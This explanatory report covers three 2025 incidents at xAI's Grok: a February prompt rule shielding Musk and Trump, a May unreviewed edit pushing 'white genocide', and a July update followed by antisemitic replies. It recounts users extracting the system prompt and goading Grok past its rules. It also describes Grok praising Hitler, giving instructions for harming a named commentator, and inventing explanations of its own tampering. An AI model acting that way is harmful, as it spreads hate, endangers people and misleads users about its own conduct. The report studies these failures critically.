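# Unauthorized internal changes to xAI's Grok that became visible in its replies

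## How Grok receives its instructions and who can change them

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and it answers people in a private chat app and in public on the social network X. Three times in 2025, somebody inside xAI made a change and Grok's replies went visibly wrong. In February and May, the change was a new instruction that, by xAI's account, nobody had properly approved. In July, it was a software update, which xAI never called unauthorized. Grok then posted antisemitic replies until the company switched it off.

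Outsiders rarely see an AI company's internal mistakes. They saw these because each one was in the text that Grok receives before it answers. A mistake could also have occurred in several other parts of the system.

### Who runs Grok

In March 2025 xAI merged with X Corp., which operates X, so one group has since owned both Grok and the network it posts on. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought that group in February 2026. The prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing (*S-1/A*) groups Grok and X in an "AI segment". xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). According to Chu (2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*), Musk said in October that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence".

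People use Grok in two main ways. They can chat with it privately in a phone app, at grok.com or through an icon inside X. Since March 2025, they have also been able to tag the @grok account in posts on X, and it replies publicly. The heise online article *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described the new feature that month.

Grok on X also follows different rules from the Grok app. xAI refers people who use Grok on X to X's own terms of service. *Grok by xAI*, a review by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for children, found that the @grok account works under different content policies from the app and is more accepting of hate speech and conspiracy theories.

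### From a tagged post to a public reply

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. In about half of them, the user had tagged the bot deep inside a thread. Very few tagged it in the opening post. A fairly typical call would be a user writing "@grok is this real?" forty replies into an argument about a photograph of a flooded airport.

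The software first determines whether to reply. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that tagged it. Usage limits may explain some of the missing replies, since xAI gives non-paying users a smaller allowance, though it has not disclosed the size. An employee who can change those limits, or add a rule that skips certain posts, can prevent a reply. The user would see no response, as already happens with about 38% of posts that tag Grok.

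A question like "Is this real?" makes no sense without the photograph and argument above it, so the software also has to collect the surrounding thread. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the private assistant's instructions, lists a tool that fetches a post together with its parents and replies. The reply bot must have something equivalent, because xAI later blamed some of the July replies on the bot's tendency to follow earlier posts in the same thread. The input therefore includes posts by strangers, which xAI does not control.

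Grok can also search public posts and the web, according to X, and the model's own output determines whether it does. The post search in the July instructions returns ten results by default and can exclude named accounts or search only those accounts. An employee can influence the answer by adding an instruction to ignore certain sources, as happened in February, or by changing the search code so that it never returns some sources. Search can also produce bad answers without an employee changing anything. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about itself, according to an xAI explanation that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in July 2025.

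xAI's own instructions reach Grok through a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. A prompt template is a system prompt with blanks that software fills in when a request arrives. xAI published its templates in May 2025, and a copy survives in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site. The template for the reply bot is short and has two blanks, one for the user's question and one for an analysis of the post. The analysis is apparently the output of an earlier pass by the model, and the template describes it as "a first-pass internet search" whose results "are NOT your beliefs". The rest of the template consists of rules to reply in the language of the question, use at most 750 characters, be balanced and neutral, be "extremely skeptical", and not defer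 blindly to mainstream authority.

An employee can tamper with Grok's instructions either by editing the template's fixed wording, which then applies to every reply, or by changing what the software puts into the blanks, which is easier to miss. The template for the private assistant has a blank named dynamic_prompt, and the file doesn't show what goes there. That template also has blanks for the user's custom instructions and preferred style, so a strange answer in the private app may come from the user's own settings. The reply bot's template has no such blanks, so those settings can't explain a bizarre post.

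Ordinary software fetches the thread, runs the search, fills in the template, sends the result to the model and posts the reply. This sequence of steps is called the code path. Code on this path can also add its own text, and in July an update attached instructions that xAI had already retired. In a statement reproduced on the page *groks instructies*, xAI said the cause was in "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and was independent of the language model.

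The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's messages as one continuous text. Markers separate the two, but they don't show which employee wrote an instruction or whether a colleague approved it, so an unauthorized instruction works as well as an approved one.

The model's response to that text depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Employees can change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which is a shorter round of extra training on chosen examples, or they can train a new model. Weights can produce behavior that no instruction mentions. Willison looked into why Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, and found nothing about Musk in the system prompt or the search instructions. His best guess was that the model did this because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

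Last, a filter may check the finished reply. xAI has published very little about this step. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that after the May episode xAI promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers its automated systems had missed, so some automatic check existed. It is unclear whether that check ran before a reply was posted or only afterwards. Anyone with access to such a filter could loosen it or extend it to block a subject.

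Grok's verdict on the flooded airport then appears under the user's post. Probably not many people will read it, because half of the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after two days. Grok posted a median of about 14,200 replies an hour, far too many for staff to read before they go up. In its July statement, xAI called feedback from X users "a significant help to monitoring".

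### How fast a change works, and how hard it is to undo

xAI has not published timings for most of this. The ones below are rough and typical of software of this kind.

| What an employee changes | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | Minutes | Put the old text back |
| Values that fill the template's blanks | Minutes, possibly for some users only | Put the old value back, if anyone kept a record of it |
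| Search instructions or search code | Minutes for an instruction, hours for code | Restore the old version |
| Other code on the path, including filters | Hours | Roll back the update, after working out which update it was |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Hours to days of training, then testing | Reload the earlier weights |
| Weights, by building a new model | Months | Go back to the old model and lose the improvements |

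Quick to undo doesn't mean quickly undone. The July update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time and xAI disabled the reply bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day, some sixteen hours later. Mei and colleagues measured an average of about 13,100 replies an hour that autumn. At that rate, sixteen hours comes to roughly 210,000 replies. (The rate in July may have been different.)

The weights are also hard to edit. Engineers can swap one set for another in minutes if they kept the old files, but they can't delete one bad habit, because no single number holds it. Musk ran into this problem in July. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quoted a post in which he complained of having spent several hours on the system prompt when there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the general-purpose model that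 comes out of the main training run, and his remedy was to wait for the next one. For Grok's habit of looking up Musk's views, xAI chose the quicker fix of adding a line to the prompt, as Willison noted.

People edit Grok's prompt when they want a same-day fix. The prompt is also the easiest part of the system for one person to change alone, because an edit takes only write access and a few sentences of English. A training run takes a lot of computing power, and colleagues tend to notice it. Someone made the May change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m.

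### Code review and logs

Code review requires a second person to approve a change before it goes live. This reviewer compares the old and new lines, then approves the change or sends it back. Some companies treat review as a custom, which a person in a hurry can ignore. Others build it into their systems, so that the software blocks any release without an approval. Even these systems usually have a way to bypass review, because someone has to be able to repair the site at night when no reviewer is awake.

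A log records who changed what and when, but it doesn't prevent changes. The company can use it afterwards to find out which change did the damage, but only if the log records enough. A complete history of the template's wording doesn't show what the software put into the blanks on a given night, so the company also has to store the finished text that went to the model.

Prompts are hard to control through review. Because a prompt looks like a setting, a company may let staff edit it through an internal web page that bypasses the review its code gets. Even a reviewer who reads the new wording can't easily foresee its effect. One of the lines that xAI blamed for the July replies asked Grok to respond "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and many sensible reviewers would have approved it. To catch the problem, a company has to test the model with the line in place and real posts as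 input. xAI's July statement described roughly this kind of testing, first on the model alone and then on the model inside the reply bot, with the bot's system prompt and a range of X users' personas.

xAI has disclosed much less about how it reviews prompts. In its statement on the May 2025 episode, included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said somebody had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes" but did not explain how.

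### Three meanings of "unauthorized"

In all of these accounts, an unauthorized change is one the company says was made without proper approval. The phrase can cover three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, an employee makes a change without asking anybody, perhaps because no rule requires them to ask. The remedy is to make such a rule. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, described the February change in roughly this way, saying that the employee had altered the prompt "without asking anyone", a quote Willison preserved.

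Alternatively, the rule exists and someone bypasses it, which is what xAI said happened in May. The February change also belongs here if the same rule was already in force then, which xAI has not made clear. A company with this problem needs a technical control that blocks unauthorized changes, rather than relying on employees to follow the rule, and it needs to find out who could override that control.

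In the remaining case, which is less clear, a change passes review, goes live and embarrasses the company, and management then disowns it. "Unauthorized" is the wrong word for such a change because somebody approved it, and tighter access controls would not have prevented it. By xAI's own account, none of the 2025 episodes fits this description. The July episode comes closest, since xAI disowned the results and blamed an "unintended action" of the code, but it never claimed that the update lacked approval. However, a company has an obvious motive to blame a rogue employee for a decision that turned out badly. Outsiders can't check such a claim without the review records, because the replies on X would look the same in every case.

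### The three episodes of 2025

- **February 2025:** An employee adds an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.
- **May 14, 2025:** Somebody gets round code review and changes the reply bot's prompt, and Grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies.
- **July 7–8, 2025:** A code update attaches retired instructions to the reply bot's prompt, and Grok posts antisemitic replies until xAI disables the bot.

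## The February and May 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

### February: a rule about sources

xAI released Grok 3, then its newest model, in the third week of February 2025, and within days users on X were passing around its more awkward answers. When they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok put Donald Trump first. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI dealt with the death penalty answer by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on such cases.

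A user soon found another line that looked like the same kind of patch. eWeek reported that the user asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and had it "print out all instructions" it followed in looking for an answer. Grok's list included the rule "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In a February 23 post reproduced by MacRumors (2025), a user called Wyatt Walls said the rule was in the part of the prompt that handles search results.

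The printout alone would be weak evidence, because chatbots sometimes make up a system prompt when asked for it. Business Insider, in a report excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025), found the same rule in Grok's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which users could view by switching on a setting. xAI then confirmed that the rule was real.

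The rule about sources worked badly, and in the exchange Business Insider described, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title. Such a rule can keep articles out of an answer, but Grok had also learned a lot about Musk in training. VentureBeat reported that week that Walls had bypassed the rule altogether, and that Grok had produced a foul-mouthed tirade addressed to both men.

Igor Babuschkin, who ran engineering at xAI, said the company reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. Walls's post and Babuschkin's confirmation are dated the same Sunday, so the removal probably took hours. xAI has not said when it added the rule. Babuschkin described it as a reaction to negative posts on X, and if he meant the posts that followed Grok 3's release, the rule was live for a week at most. MacRumors found that by February 25 Grok was again mentioning both men in answers about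 misinformation.

In April, The Decoder put the same question to Grok 2 and Grok 3, and both now replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the question was rephrased. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, so the outlet suspected fine-tuning or some other control that users can't read. When somebody asked for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The softer answers could also be a side effect of ordinary retraining. Either way, Grok was by then giving roughly the answer that the February rule was apparently meant to produce, but without a visible instruction that users could point to.

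### Babuschkin's explanations side by side

Babuschkin answered critics in a series of posts on X. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) collects several of them, and Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) includes the longest one in full.

| Explanation | His words, or the press account of them | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asked nobody | The employee acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" | Nolan |
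| Reviewers missed the change | It slipped through review before a larger update went live | The Decoder |
| The employee came from OpenAI | The employee "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| Musk had no part in it | "Elon was not involved at any point" | Windows Central |
| The open prompts did their job | "the system is working as it should" | Windows Central |

"Asked nobody" and "missed in review" seem to conflict, because sending a change to a reviewer is a way of asking a colleague to confirm it. They can both be true if the employee included the line in a larger batch of changes. For example, in an update with two hundred altered lines, the employee could have never mentioned the one about Musk and Trump, and the reviewer could have skimmed the batch and approved it. The Decoder's mention of a larger update suggests this explanation.

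If a colleague approved the update with the line inside it, nobody bypassed review, and the change was unauthorized only in the sense that no one had knowingly agreed to it. xAI would then need more careful reviewers. If the employee instead put the line straight into the live prompt, no reviewer had a chance to catch it. Babuschkin's phrase "pushing the change" fits a direct edit a little better, but he seems never to have said which happened.

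Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, immediately asked whether people really could change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user, Chet Long, replied that of course they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, objected to a manager publicly "throwing an employee under the bus". VentureBeat collected all three replies. Soto worked for a competitor and Long offered no evidence, but De Kraker's surprise suggests that he expected xAI, his former employer, to have a review step.

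The remark about OpenAI explains very little. According to MacRumors, users quickly pointed out that Babuschkin had himself come from OpenAI. Even if the new hire had misread xAI's culture, that wouldn't explain how a line written by one person reached the public.

No direct evidence contradicts the claim that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin said in a post quoted by eWeek that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". This is plausible because xAI had just used a prompt edit to suppress an embarrassing answer about Trump, and a new employee who saw that could easily conclude that such edits were welcome. The employee could have acted to protect Musk without an order from him, though presumably with some idea of what he would like.

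Babuschkin had a better case on the open prompts, since users found the rule and xAI removed it. But the prompts were open only in the sense that xAI made little effort to stop users from extracting them. xAI had not yet announced a public copy that users could check for changes, and the prompt even told Grok never to display it. The Decoder reported Babuschkin's explanation that this line was there to keep Grok from including its prompt in answers by accident. That is plausible, because Grok revealed the prompt when simply asked. Still, the discovery depended on someone outside xAI asking a particular question, and the staff who ran the prompt had not caught the rule.

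### May 14: South Africa under every post

The May change concerned "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being systematically killed because of their race. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that South African police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most attackers are after money or goods. The subject was in the news that week, after Trump announced the arrival of a first group of Afrikaner refugees on Monday, May 12. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had long promoted the claim.

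xAI said someone altered the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on Wednesday, May 14. It gave the time in "PST", although California was on daylight time. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* takes this to mean 3:15 a.m. in California, or 6:15 a.m. in New York. According to The Decoder, Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the results that day.

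Users were asking Grok about everything except South Africa:

- A baseball podcast wanted statistics for the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure and went on to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to Afrikaners.
- Someone asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph on white genocide.
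- Another user requested a message from Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game Fortnite, and got it, with South Africa at the end.
- Under a video of a small pig, a user asked for "analysis". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Grok discussed murders on farms.

Grok apologized to users who complained, but sometimes continued its off-topic replies. In one exchange that The Decoder described, it called them "not ideal" and then brought up South Africa again. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* mentions a reply on the subject in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

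The replies were less one-sided than their reputation suggests. In the HBO answer, Grok wrote that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime, and that it was skeptical of "both narratives". At the end of the Henderson answer, it noted that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide. If the change was meant to make Grok advocate the genocide claim, it fell short, because Grok kept raising the claim without quite endorsing it.

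xAI has never published the time of the fix. 404 Media wrote that Grok went on about South Africa "all afternoon" on Wednesday and had calmed down within a few hours of starting. If that means an afternoon on the East Coast, the altered prompt was live for close to eleven hours by 5 p.m., rather longer than the few hours in which people noticed it. Perhaps few users were awake to see the early replies, or perhaps the change took effect gradually. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured that autumn, eleven hours would come to about 140,000 replies. The bot was only two months old in May and probably answered fewer, and some of its replies may have stayed on topic.

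Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone deleted many of the offending replies after the fix. On Thursday, Nolan and Smith found Grok calling white genocide a widely debunked claim. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is timestamped 9:50 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, so xAI had released its explanation by then, at most forty-three hours after the change.

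### Grok's account of its instructions, and the recovered text

Until then, the only explanation had come from Grok. In some replies, it wrote that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. When Nolan and Smith asked about the HBO answer, Grok attributed it to "an instruction I received from my creators at xAI" and wrote that this instruction conflicted with its design.

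Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, obtained what Grok presented as the verbatim text of the instructions. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, includes the longest version. Its main command is to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". It also asks Grok to acknowledge that the issue is complex, but to work this perspective into responses "even if the query is unrelated". The rest calls for more primary data and skepticism toward mainstream narratives that dismiss the claims, and tells Grok not to support violence or genocide.

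The text closely matches the replies. It would explain both the off-topic paragraphs and the odd hedging about complexity and unreliable sources. But the match is only weak evidence that the text is genuine, because Grok can search X, and by Wednesday afternoon X was full of people quoting the strange replies and guessing at the cause. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, pointed out that Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that somebody had tampered with it. If it had read those posts and reports, Grok could have written a suitable instruction on request. Tufekci herself warned that the text might be a hallucination, meaning a plausible invention by the model.

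Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that Grok had pieced together roughly what happened and that the real change was somewhere other than its system prompt. In several replies Grok had referred to a "Post Analysis", which Fraser took to be the work of a separate model that searches the web and X and passes its findings to the reply bot. If someone had given the South Africa instruction to that model, a user who extracted Grok's system prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

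Fraser's idea later gained some support. The reply bot's template, which xAI published after the episode, has a blank for an analysis of the post. The Henderson reply also changes subject with the words "Regarding the South African context", as if someone had already raised it. A model might write this if the analysis it received mentioned the subject. However, xAI said the change was made to the reply bot's prompt, and a direct instruction there could produce the same wording. xAI may also have used "prompt" loosely, to include the analysis step.

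The wording of the February rule is much better supported than that of the May instruction. xAI confirmed the February wording, and users saw it in two places. For May, xAI confirmed only that an instruction on a political topic existed. The evidence for its exact wording is output from Grok, which the instruction had disrupted.

### Why one topic spread to unrelated replies

A system prompt applies to every reply, so most of its rules are general, such as the reply bot's limit on length. A rule about one subject affects other conversations unless its author adds a condition, such as "when a user asks about South Africa", and the model follows that condition. Without one, a model asked about a shortstop is also under instruction to deliver the rule's message. It can do both by answering the question and then adding the message, as Grok did in the Henderson and HBO replies.

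If the recovered text is genuine, its author told Grok to bring up South Africa even when a query was unrelated. xAI described the change more narrowly, saying that it directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which sounds like a rule for questions about that topic. It is therefore unclear whether someone wanted South Africa in every reply or merely wrote a clumsy instruction.

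Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the indiscriminate replies were a sign of a prompt edit. He reasoned that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt, and said that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that clash with other instructions. But he didn't rule out a change to the weights. Fine-tuning can go wrong so that a model applies a newly learned pattern everywhere. In 2024, Anthropic also deliberately produced a fixation in a version of its model Claude, which kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To do that, Anthropic first had to find the parts of the network that represent the bridge and then amplify them.

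xAI's statement later settled this in favor of the prompt. The clumsiness was not unique to xAI, either. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project traced those pictures to a line in the prompt that asked for different genders and ethnicities in "each depiction including people". The line had no exception for historical subjects, so the model applied it to Vikings as well.

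The February rule applied only to sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, so a search for baseball statistics would hardly ever have triggered it. Users could notice the rule only if they asked about misinformation.

### xAI's statement and its three promises

xAI published its statement from the company account on X. VentureBeat reprinted it in full, and it is short enough to go through point by point.

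xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X. That confirmed the theory most outsiders had settled on. It also limited the problem to the public bot, and the well-known examples do come from there. xAI described the result only as a specific response on a political topic, without naming South Africa. The change, it said, violated its "internal policies and core values", and the company had conducted a "thorough investigation". Any such investigation took less than two days, and xAI published neither the inserted text nor the name of the person responsible. Finally, it acknowledged that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes.

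Three promises followed, which IT-Online, a South African technology site, also set out one by one:

1. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
3. It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

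xAI began to publish prompts within days. The promise also puts Babuschkin's February posts in a different light. He had said then that xAI was keeping its prompts open, yet in May the company announced publication as something new, "starting now".

The added checks matter most for a change like this one because they would stop it before it went live. With this wording, xAI also in effect admitted that until May an employee could modify the prompt without review. xAI did not describe the checks, so an outsider can't tell whether it built a technical barrier or wrote a stricter rule. The monitoring team would shorten an episode but not prevent it. If one had been on duty at 3:15 that morning, it could have noticed the South Africa replies well before a reporter did.

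Commentators cautiously welcomed the promises. Platformer called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (2025), the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta said that publishing the prompts could be either a positive step or "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

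### The Holocaust replies

On May 15, the day of xAI's statement, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok cited historical records for a figure of around six million, then wrote that it was skeptical of that number because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. The Independent reported that Rolling Stone broke the story and that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

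Grok gave users conflicting explanations for its Holocaust answer. In a reply quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*, Grok attributed the answer to the May 14 change, which it said had made it question mainstream narratives and which xAI had corrected by May 15. In one of two other replies quoted by Futurism, Grok attributed the answer to a programming error on May 14. In the other, it wrote that the answer had been "nuanced, not skeptical" and that isolated incidents did not show broad reprogramming.

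Press accounts also differ on whether xAI itself attributed the reply to the unauthorized change. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it did. The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that somebody mistook Grok's replies for the company's position. Those replies are poor evidence, because by then Grok could read xAI's statement on X and repeat its explanation.

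The best argument for a common cause is that the recovered text calls for skepticism toward mainstream narratives that dismiss white genocide. The Decoder suggested that Grok might have applied the same skepticism to the Holocaust. The instruction about South Africa affected a reply to a question about HBO, so it could plausibly have affected replies about the Holocaust too.

The timing counts against the inserted text having shaped the reply Nolan and Smith found on Thursday, in which Grok dismissed the white genocide claim. Grok had stopped talking about South Africa on Wednesday, so the text may already have been gone. It could have influenced Thursday's reply only if xAI removed it in stages, or if Grok found the earlier replies through search.

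Another, simpler explanation may be the rule in xAI's published template to be "extremely skeptical" and not defer blindly to mainstream authority. Fortune (2025) dates that rule to a prompt update about two months before July, so it was probably in force around the time of the Holocaust reply. It could well lead a model to cast doubt on a death toll it associates with mainstream sources, without any unauthorized change. But the rule can't be the full explanation, because by May 21 The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources while the skeptical wording was still in the published template. A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so the template could still have produced one bad reply.

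xAI could check this by running the question many times under the approved prompt, with and without the inserted text. It has not published such a test. On the available evidence, the approved wording is at least as good an explanation as the unauthorized change, and a less comfortable one for xAI, because it would mean that the company's own instructions produced the reply.

### Who made the May change

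xAI's statement left the culprit anonymous. The AI Futures Project wrote that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but xAI had been more careful. It used the word "employees" only in its promise about future checks. Grok supplied the missing detail in a reply that VentureBeat quoted, writing that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". Grok has no way of knowing that, since nothing in a prompt identifies its author.

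The only support for the claim that an employee acted alone in May is xAI's word and Babuschkin's account of an employee doing something similar in February. An outsider could accept that claim for lack of a better explanation, but two such employees in three months is a lot, and both edits pushed Grok toward Musk's side of an argument. If employees were independently adding their own politics, some edits should have gone the other way. Two cases are too few to prove anything, though, and users may have missed others.

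Many people suspected Musk. Landymore wrote that he was "exactly the kind of person" who would do it, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, remarked that Musk and his chatbot had become fixated on the same subject at the same time. Gizmodo made the most specific case. On May 13, Musk had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, commenting "So many crosses". The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the monument commemorated farmers of every race, and the prompt was changed the next morning.

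So Musk had a recent motive and a precedent. In 2023, as Platformer first reported, he had his engineers change X's ranking software after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. Gizmodo also pointed out that Musk was traveling in the Middle East with Trump when the change was made, at 3:15 a.m. in California and 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. The time difference makes him less likely to have been asleep, but it isn't evidence that he was editing prompts, and Gizmodo said it had no proof of his involvement.

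When a Rolling Stone writer put the theory to Grok, it replied that Musk was the boss and wouldn't need to "sneak around like some intern". Grok's reply isn't evidence of what happened, but the argument is worth addressing, because an owner who wants a different prompt can simply order one. But an order from the owner is also a very effective way to bypass code review, and the only evidence that anyone acted in secret is xAI's description of the change as unauthorized.

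Gizmodo offered another possibility, that workers at xAI saw Grok correcting Musk about the crosses and wanted to tilt the bot in his favor. This fits the evidence best because it would explain the timing, direction and poor execution of the edit, and it closely resembles the motive Babuschkin had given for February. It also requires no order from Musk. However, no document or witness supports it, and the same evidence fits almost as well with an employee following an instruction as with one acting out of eagerness.

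Other theories have less support. VentureBeat raised the possibility of a disgruntled employee making a statement, and the change certainly embarrassed Musk. But if the recovered text is even roughly right, its author acknowledged complexity and ruled out support for violence, which would be strange for a saboteur. VentureBeat also raised the possibility of a bad experiment. The investor Paul Graham had compared the replies to "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch", and the botched result does look like untested work. But an experiment that reached the live bot by accident would not require anyone to circumvent review on purpose, and xAI said that someone had circumvented it.

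xAI's edit logs and review records would probably show whose account made the change, though perhaps not who had asked for it. The company has released neither. Musk, DiResta observed, kept posting through the episode about South African politics and his new character in the video game Diablo, and did not directly acknowledge what Grok had been doing.

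## The July 2025 update and the antisemitic replies

xAI never called the July change unauthorized. By its account, the company released a software update that had an effect nobody intended. The episode still belongs with those of February and May, because a process inside the company failed and the public found out from Grok's replies. The replies were also far worse this time. On July 8, a bot that many people use to check facts recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with Jews.

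### From Musk's announcement to the apology

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for some time. When Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). NPR noted that Grok's statement was true. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users "should notice a difference".

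Some of the difference soon appeared in the prompt that xAI publishes. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) reported that on Sunday, July 6, xAI added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another new line told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI apparently also removed safeguards that told Grok to treat X posts and search results with caution. Wyatt Walls, who had publicized the February rule, noticed they were gone, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *No Grok No*, a post in his AI newsletter.

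The first complaints were about party politics. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The story, published at 7:53 a.m. California time on July 8, didn't mention Hitler.

| Date and Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
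| Friday, July 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| Sunday, July 6 | xAI publishes the line about "politically incorrect" claims |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 p.m. | xAI updates code upstream of the reply bot |
| Tuesday, July 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| July 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the reply bot off |
| July 8, evening | xAI says it is removing posts, and deletes the July 6 line |
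| Wednesday, July 9 | Musk calls Grok "too compliant"; xAI launches Grok 4 that evening |
| Friday, July 11, late evening | xAI apologizes, in posts that carry the date July 12 |
| Tuesday, July 15 | xAI explains why Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" |

The exact hours come from xAI. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* used GitHub logs to date both edits to the public prompt. Press reports differ on whether the bot stopped in the afternoon or the evening, which may be because 3:13 p.m. in California is 6:13 p.m. in New York. NPR noted that Grok kept answering with images for a while after its text replies stopped.

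### What Grok posted on July 8

The worst known series of replies began when, according to Wired, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in military fatigues in a TikTok screenshot. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg and wrote that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in that week's Texas floods. It then remarked on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Neo-Nazis have long used that phrase to harass Jews online.

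The identification was wrong. NPR found that what looked like the same video had appeared on TikTok as early as 2021. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had apparently posted the comments about the floods, but a post quoted in *No Grok No* described it as a troll account that used stolen and AI-generated photos.

When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok explained that the surname was Jewish and added stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, posted about it with delight. Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question." In another reply quoted by Maginative, it described camps as effective.

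Many users then tried to get more such replies from Grok. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, NPR reported, and other users prompted it to write violent rape stories. The Wall Street Journal reported that Grok published instructions for harming Will Stancil, a political commentator on X.

Mowshowitz suggests that Grok's use of the name "MechaHitler", a robot villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, began when a user made it choose between that name and a mock-Jewish one. He thought it a bit of a stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, though he believed any other chatbot would have avoided the trap. However, Wired found that Grok was using the name repeatedly by Tuesday evening.

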